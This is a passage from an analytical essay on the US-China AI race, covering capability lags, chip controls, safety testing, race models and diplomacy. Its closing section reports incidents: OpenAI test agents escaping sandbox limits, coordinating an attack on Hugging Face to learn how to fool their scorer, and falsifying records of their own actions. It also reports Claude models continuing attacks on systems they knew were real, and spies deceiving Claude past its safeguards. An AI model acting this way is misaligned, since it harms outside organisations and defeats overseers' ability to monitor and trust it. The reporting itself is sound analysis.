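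Chinese companies became more ambitious in 2026. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes Beijing's alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, its flaw-finding model. Officials pushed Chinese companies to match it, and Z.ai said in August that it had matched Mythos. In July, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told employees the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves.

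By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's author has the impression that Chinese companies are beginning to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

Zhipu is now pursuing self-improvement, the process that Amodei considers most dangerous. This weakens the claim, common in early 2026, that China is interested only in practical uses of AI. But so far Zhipu has only announced a plan to its employees, and self-improvement takes a great deal of computing power for experiments.

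China's response to Mythos supports both sides of the argument about whether China would continue if American companies stopped. Chinese officials told companies to catch up without waiting for an agreement, and they would probably do the same after the next American advance. But they were alarmed by an American release. If American companies had held back, Beijing would have had one less reason to hurry, and Chinese engineers would not have known that such a system was possible.

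### How many months behind

A lag in months usually means the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match it. Suppose an American model that scores 60 on a test comes out in January, and the first Chinese model to score 60 comes out in July. The lag is six months, even if the best American model has reached 75 by then.

Estimates made in 2026 differ by a factor of two or more. The lowest is in Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He spent 35 years helping American companies do business in China, and he opposes Washington's strategy of denying the country technology.

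| Source | Date | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Two to three months, down from 12 to 14 | "Recent market data" |
| Chan | April 2026 | Several months or more | Industry tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks for agents |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several months | Estimates of models' intelligence, which it calls uncertain |
| VandeHei | September 2026 | About half a year | The think tank CSIS and most of the experts Axios consults |

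ChinaTalk puts the lag at six or seven months, close to VandeHei's figure. He adds that the lag cannot be measured very reliably and that every new model changes the estimates.

Graylin supports his low figure partly by citing the popularity of Chinese models. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. By September, five of the six were, yet VandeHei still put Chinese companies half a year behind. Price may explain the models' popularity, since Graylin says they cost about a tenth as much as American ones.

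He also says that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few per cent of the leading American ones. Such a gap can be larger than it looks, because a model that gets 94 per cent of an easy test right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 97. The difference can grow on a long task, where one mistake may ruin everything that follows.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and Z.ai said that it had matched the system in August. By this other rough measure, the lag would be about four months in one kind of skill. The true lag between the laboratories was probably longer, because the match is Z.ai's own claim and Anthropic had the model before releasing it. American companies also hold some models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a comparison of released models misses that part of their lead.

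A lead of a few months may be worth little in war if the armed forces are slow to use it. Graylin writes that American approval of AI systems for classified work can take more than 12 months. Recent reports suggest that planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations in Iran. He believes that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If, hypothetically, China built an equally good model six months later but approved it nine months faster, its army would have the model three months before the American army did. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that a regime could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Even a lead of a few months would then matter a great deal, provided that the leader could deploy as fast.

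### The gap in chips

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in AI models. An analysis that Anthropic cites estimates that the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 per cent of the total processing power of those Nvidia makes, falling to 2 per cent in 2027.

That compares the output of two companies, not the computing power that each country's laboratories can use. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which widens the gap, but Chinese companies narrow it by buying from other domestic chipmakers and obtaining Nvidia chips. Another study estimates that American companies would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

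The gap in spending is also large. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

China's main difficulty is manufacturing. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and print each layer in several steps, which produces more faulty chips and raises the cost of each working one. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the newer machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

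Electricity is China's great advantage. The country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies struggle to find enough power for new data centers. If China got a large supply of chips, it could therefore put them to use quickly.

Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. Chinese companies actually lag by about half a year or less, so they must be making up the difference in some other way. The dispute over how they do it matters for policy.

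### How Chinese laboratories keep up

Anthropic says Chinese labs get around American export rules. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centers in Southeast Asia on chips that American companies may not sell to China. This is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close the loophole, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May.

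Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also distill American models through thousands of accounts opened under false names. OpenAI and Google say they have found such campaigns too. All three companies sell the models being copied, so they have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. But Anthropic also cites an article in China's state media that called distillation a "back door" the laboratories depend on.

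Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but says it doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese engineers have also found ways to do more with fewer chips. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Other methods store the parameters less precisely. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory, usually with a small loss of quality. American laboratories use these methods too, but Chinese ones have had to make them central to their research.

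Graylin goes further and says that most or all laboratories distill each other's models. He points out that an American company, Cursor, built a coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Kimi is an open-weight model, so Cursor didn't need false accounts to get it.

If Anthropic is right, the United States could extend its lead to 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes. Chan's account suggests a smaller gain, because a ban on smuggling wouldn't remove what Chinese engineers have learned. Neither estimates how much of China's catching up comes from each method.

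Chan and Anthropic also disagree about the long-term effect of export controls. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but have pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry faster. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of it in 2025. Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in chips years before the controls and still can't make enough of them. Both can be right, since Huawei can win customers at home while falling further behind Nvidia. The rising market share of Chinese chips shows that the country's laboratories are switching suppliers, but they may still lack enough computing power.

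Graylin treats the narrowing of the model gap as proof that the controls don't work. His figures show that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls, but it might have closed altogether if Chinese companies had been free to buy whatever they liked. Executives at Chinese laboratories say that a lack of chips holds them back most.

The chip gap also means the United States would lose less by pausing. An American company that stops training for three months keeps its data centers and can start again with far more computing power than its Chinese rivals. It would lose more if a rival used the time to begin recursive self-improvement, though that also takes a lot of computing power. Defenders of a short pause can therefore cite Anthropic's evidence for export controls.

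### Safety tests of Chinese models

The case that China's laboratories are less careful rests largely on three findings that Anthropic cites. The first is that, in 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

A laboratory can test a model without publishing the results, so the count may underestimate how much testing takes place. Even so, a buyer, a foreign government or a rival laboratory can't rely on results it hasn't seen. Secrecy also makes a race more dangerous, since an American company that knows nothing about a rival's precautions may assume the worst and cut back its own.

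The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested models with plainly malicious requests and a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's training to refuse them. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

An American agency did the testing, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. Still, the result covers only one model from May 2025 and one technique, while a real attacker can try many techniques. R1-0528 is also open-weight, so better refusals would mainly have stopped people without the skill or patience to train them away.

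A newer independent assessment, published in April 2026, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Anthropic doesn't give the rates. The finding matters because such weapons could cause a catastrophe, while many of the malicious requests in a general test could not.

The harm a model does also depends on how good its answers are. A very capable model that complies once in a hundred attempts may give a terrorist a missing step that he couldn't get from a library or from a weak model that always complies. A lag of half a year makes Chinese models somewhat less dangerous at any given moment, but this protection is temporary. If Chinese companies publish models that match the American ones of six months earlier, anyone can download the abilities that American companies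 were guarding then.

Chinese companies make most of these releases for commercial reasons. Graylin explains that Alibaba published its Qwen models to win customers for its cloud service, and DeepSeek published its own to attract researchers. The government also encourages open models, and its AI+ Initiative asks universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. Anthropic has noticed some Chinese laboratories keeping their best models private, which would reduce this danger but also make those models harder for outsiders to examine.

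All three findings concern misuse or openness, not whether a laboratory can keep control of its own agents. Several American companies failed to do that in 2026, although they were more careful about users' requests. The evidence supports the view that a Chinese lead would increase the risk of misuse, but it doesn't show that Chinese laboratories would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

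There are also reasons to worry about safety at Chinese laboratories. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society, and that American researchers may see more dangerous behavior because their models are more advanced. Some engineers in China regard an existential threat as distant because their own models are less advanced. If that is why they are less cautious, they may become more careful as they catch up, although the American companies had their worst accidents at that stage.

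Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI systems make decisions. That would be more than the company had raised in total, according to Transformer, so it is better to judge the company by what it actually spends than by this promise.

### Chinese rules

Chinese companies face tighter regulation than American ones in some respects. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says the government reviews models before the public can use them. Beijing has also required companies to get permission before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which slows its own laboratories.

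Many of these rules have a political purpose. Mint reports that they include censoring chatbots to make them repeat the Communist Party's positions and avoid disturbing social stability. A company can pass such a review with a model that refuses to discuss the party's history but explains how to make a nerve agent. Still, officials who can block a release for political reasons could also block one because it might help people make weapons, without needing a new law.

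In the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition, published in September, adds that AI is increasingly able to deceive. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

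The framework is non-binding guidance, and Chinese regulators tend to act late. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who contributed to the DigiChina forum, describes what the five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new technology develop and intervene quickly once a specific danger appears. This worked well enough for online shopping, where a regulator could correct a mistake after people had lost money, but it would fail against a catastrophe that came without warning.

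A one-party state can act on a warning faster than a democracy. Zhang notes that China's hierarchy can quickly align laws, permits and local trials once it decides that an industry is strategic. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, Beijing could order every laboratory in the country to stop the same day. It is uncertain whether it would do so while behind the United States, because the officials who could give that order are also pressing the laboratories to catch up.

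## How company and state races differ and drive each other

An American company with a competitor close behind is in a similar position to those Chinese officials, since both may take risks that they would avoid if they had no rival. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. They differ in several ways:

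| | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Several in each country | Two |
| What a loser stands to lose | Sales, staff and perhaps the company | Security and perhaps independence |
| What each knows of the others | A good deal, from products, prices and staff who change jobs | Less, especially about military and secret projects |
| Authority above them | Courts and regulators | None that can compel either |
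| Could it turn into war? | No | Yes |

More competitors make the companies' race more dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, five moderately hostile teams (an enmity of 0.5) run a higher risk of disaster than two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster, at least when skill matters only moderately. So the hostility between the United States and China doesn't by itself make their race more dangerous than the companies' race.

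States have stronger reasons than companies both to win a race and to be careful. A state has more to lose if its rival wins, but it would also suffer more from a catastrophe, because it could lose its whole population, while a company can lose no more than it is worth.

Knowing more about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that one is far ahead, but may cut their precautions drastically when they discover they are nearly level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness usually lowers the risk overall, except in races where a small lead makes victory very likely. People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive strategic advantage have this kind of race in mind.

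The most important difference is that companies, unlike states, have authorities above them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 also places enforceable duties on AI companies. If a law requires every competitor in a market to take the same expensive precaution, none has to fear that a rival will skip it.

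Ferguson wrote in June that only financial and physical limits constrained either race. The European Commission has since gained its powers to enforce the AI Act, but the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. A developer in California can use a dangerous model internally long before selling it in Europe.

No regulator can fine the United States or China, and the United Nations Security Council can't force either to act because both have a veto. They can sign a treaty, but each would have to enforce it by threatening to leave, impose sanctions or, at worst, attack. The race between states could therefore end in catastrophe even if every AI system worked as its makers intended.

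### Being ahead or behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models when a state will deploy a dangerous technology before learning to control it. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. Each state then has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and at the third level it can deploy the technology safely.

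Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth −1 to both states. Since *e* is less than 1, each would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose both states are at the second level and plan to wait until one reaches the third. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. If one state tries the weaker version instead, the attempt has a probability *a* of ending the race, in victory or disaster, and a probability *d* of causing a disaster. Ending the race saves the state its expected loss of *e*/2, so the attempt is worth making if *ae*/2 is greater than *d*. If *a* is 10 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the state will make the attempt whenever enmity is above 0.2.

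A state that has fallen behind has more reason to gamble. In a simplified example with invented figures, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while gambling on its less advanced technology gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is the laggard's enmity towards its rival. Waiting is then worth −*e* and gambling −0.1 − 0.7*e*, so the laggard gambles if *e* is above one third. If the chance of winning were only 2 per cent, *e* would have to be above 0.83.

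The most dangerous rival is hostile and behind, but close enough to have a chance of winning. If this rival catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely because it understands the technology better. While the rival is behind and taking risks, the leader may also take more risks to win before the rival causes a disaster. A tie is safer than a gap when hostility is high and the trailing rival is capable, but the gap is safer if hostility is moderate or the trailing rival is weak.

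This complicates the case for a long American lead. Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls will leave China 12 to 24 months behind. In the model, a gap that long would make the race safer if it left China almost no chance of winning, but could make it more dangerous if China was hostile and still able to compete. The controls may also increase that hostility. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that American controls and Chinese responses are already making each other worse, and that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Stafford and his colleagues caution against trying to adjust the gap between the two countries. Reducing hostility is a better aim, because in their model it never increases the risk.

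Making the technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. In one numerical example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above that, the laggard holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. Cutting that chance from 21 to 16 per cent could make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop holding back. Safety improvements are more likely to help when the states are very hostile, because such states are more likely to deploy their most powerful versions anyway.

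### When cooperation is possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models a simpler choice faced by two countries. Each either develops AGI carefully or accelerates by shifting resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a less than even chance, *x*, of getting AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents risks such as war or losing control of the system.

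Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. If the gain is greater than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is greater, each will be careful as long as it expects the other to be. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so that the gain is 12:

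| Outcome for one country | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| It is careful alone | 53 | 38 |

With a cost of 20, if both countries are careful, neither gains by changing course. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, even at the higher cost, because in the model the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second accelerating country raised the cost by more than 12 in this example, staying careful would be the better response to a rival that accelerates.

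Abraham and her colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which the countries profit from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. In the simplest version, each country chooses one strategy and keeps to it. With a shared cost of 5, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 7, but only when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation holds as long as careful development earns at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, it must earn at least 7 more. Cooperation is therefore harder for governments that expect AGI soon.

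If countries can react to earlier rounds, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works only if each side can detect cheating, so the RAND researchers strongly emphasize ways to verify an agreement. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds that risks that build up over time could also give countries reason to cooperate.

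The 2025 model treats each country as a single decision-maker that directs its companies. But an American government that chose the careful option would have to impose it on companies that are racing each other. Those companies try to influence the government's choice, and competition with China is one of their main arguments.

### Companies that cite China

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. An article in Transformer by one of them follows the argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese companies. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data was misused.

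The clearest case of the industry using the argument against a safety rule came in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other stated reasons, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that the argument decided the outcome.

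According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every policy the company wanted. These policies included faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Some of the connections are plausible, since a Chinese company that ignores copyright can train on more text. But OpenAI would have wanted all these policies even without a Chinese competitor.

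According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case to American intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. No public evidence of such a project has emerged.

Companies also cite competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that to stay ahead, the United States should deny China advanced chips. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to allow sales of its H20 chip to China, arguing that it was better for China to depend on chips designed in America. Each company presents a policy that serves its own interests as serving the national interest. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told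 Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

Transformer has interests of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for work on catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. The article acknowledges these links and accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

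There is good evidence that President Biden's senior officials were sincerely concerned about China. Axios reported in January 2025 that every private conversation its reporters had with them came back to China, and the officials had less to gain from exaggerating in private than in public. Leopold Aschenbrenner's conduct is harder to interpret. Soon after he published his essay on the race, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He profits if people believe him, but someone who sincerely expected the race would make the same investments.

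A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its claims about China are true. The claim that China is racing to AGI is much stronger now than it was in 2017, because Zhipu wants to build models that train themselves. Some people who cite China also support regulation. Amodei, for example, asks for both a lead over China and new laws for American companies. The evidence that companies benefit from the argument is a reason to check it carefully, especially when they use it against a rule that would barely reduce the American lead.

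### Governments that hold back

Politicians in both American parties now talk of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Altman said he wanted sensible regulation that would not slow companies down. The paper argues that talk of a race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home.

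Trump promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The administration was using competition with China as a new justification for something it already meant to do.

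Rivalry explains more of Trump's position in September 2026. He agreed with Xi on a system to warn each other about AI accidents but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Governments that fear a rival still support some kinds of control. The United States has restricted chip exports at some cost to Nvidia, and in October 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Officials are more willing to limit what a rival can buy or sell than to slow their own companies. California and Illinois have also passed AI laws while the federal government held back, perhaps partly because governors have less responsibility for national security.

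### Whether the race narrative fulfils itself

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become true. He fears a process in which American companies and officials say that China is racing, and the US government speeds up its own companies and restricts China's access to chips. China's leaders would then conclude that the United States wants to dominate their country and begin to race, which would appear to confirm the original warning.

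In RAND's model, a false belief that the rival will accelerate can come true if the shared cost is high. Both countries then prefer that neither accelerates, but each accelerates if it expects the other to. If the gain from being first is greater than the shared cost, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other, so a false belief makes no difference.

American fears of losing to China began in 2017, after China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The announcement was a choice to compete in AI, though not necessarily to build superintelligence first. This history doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, that Americans invented the contest. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story about a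 race to superintelligence.

There is some evidence that the story makes it harder to argue for safety in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. This is one person's remark, but an official who proposes slower development does have to explain why China should slow down while its rival is openly trying to dominate the field.

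The proposals to slow down have met similar suspicion in China. Its foreign ministry dismissed the American executives' calls as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Experts in the state-run *Global Times* saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to contain China. Chinese readers who regard his warnings as a tactic may also ignore the ones that are true.

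Chinese state media are friendlier to other American companies than to Anthropic. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) notes that Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited alongside Chinese companies at a conference in November, and that Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 to its own customers. It contrasts this with Washington's order against DeepSeek. The newspaper would like American companies to keep doing business in China, so it is likely to emphasize such examples. Still, its coverage suggests that Chinese distrust of Anthropic stems more from the policies the company supports than from its being American.

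Events seem to have driven China's recent acceleration more than rhetoric has. Beijing pushed its companies to catch up after Anthropic released Mythos. A government would probably react to such a powerful hacking tool even if nobody had spoken of a race. Export controls gave China another reason to build its own chip industry. The race narrative may still have contributed indirectly, because it helped win support for the controls.

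The process is also incomplete. Rendall and colleagues write that the United States and China don't yet show the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. They still think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold.

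### The US-China AI dialogue

The US and China held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. They discussed AI again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

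In September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Business Times reports that the Americans kept export controls out of the AI talks. That made agreement easier, but export controls are the part of American AI policy that does most to limit China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue within the two countries' existing trade talks.

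Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced on September 26 that the countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries were still setting up the channel for incidents. He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19.

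The dialogue is evidence that the race narrative hasn't made cooperation impossible. Bessent had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, yet he then negotiated with it. But the plans he announced contain no limit on training and no inspections, so they don't provide the verification that cooperation requires in RAND's model. They are better suited to preventing an accidental war. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident, though Beijing might not believe it.

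## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Hugging Face. In most of the incidents involving companies, as in this one, agents got into outside systems during tests. Most of the evidence about states is of governments using AI for spying, surveillance or weapons.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that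 about 1,200 agents got around these limits and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents had a narrow aim. They soon found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the automated scorer to detect this and fail them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The attack was unnecessary, because the scorer OpenAI was using didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

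No human ordered the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized it was outside their task. But as the attack grew, 533 agents were active on their message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its products have, and it was slow to see what the models were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it didn't realize how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

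Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Stopping the tests in May or early July would probably have prevented the attack, so the source of this incident was a company, although nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen.

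The investigation by Wijk and his colleagues was limited to six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals, and METR took no payment. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked contained false entries, all of them small.

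### Break-ins by other companies' models

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The earliest of the six took place in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

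Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on each time. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
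- An unreleased research model stopped when it realized that its target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is fair to the research model, which had good reason to think it was in an exercise and stopped when it learned otherwise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real and might have done so even with a correct warning about the internet. Either way, the decisions that mattered were Anthropic's and its contractor's, and both could have checked the internet connection before the tests and read the records sooner.

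Google and Meta had similar accidents, as KTVU reported. Hyams links to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Such accidents are not inevitable in hacking tests, however. METR (2026) did an initial search of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude to spy on about thirty organizations around the world. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

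People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, after the group deceived it about the purpose. It made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims over the next ten days.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it campaigns for tougher measures against Chinese AI. But the company also had a reason to keep quiet, since it was embarrassing to reveal that spies had got past Claude's safeguards.

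A foreign state was behind this campaign, which used an American company's product. Both are sources of the risk under the definition used for mixed cases, because either could have prevented this use of Claude. The campaign can count as evidence against both China, which wanted the harm, and Anthropic, whose safeguards failed.

It is less clear how much Anthropic would have changed by being stricter. The group could have used another model or hacked more slowly by hand. One company's refusal prevents less harm if another company will help. In a later case, a service that gave foreign scientists access to Claude used a competitor's more permissive model for the requests Claude refused.

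The campaign also complicates the case for an American lead. A Chinese state group apparently preferred an American model to Chinese ones, even though the American company could monitor its use. If so, the lead gave the group a better tool. A country gains less security from having the best models if its companies sell online access to them and can't tell who the customers are.

### Later cases involving states

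More cases followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of them involved governments, or people who appeared to be working for one:

| Country | Use of Claude | Link to the state, in Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Spying on more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Consistent with a known Russian espionage group |
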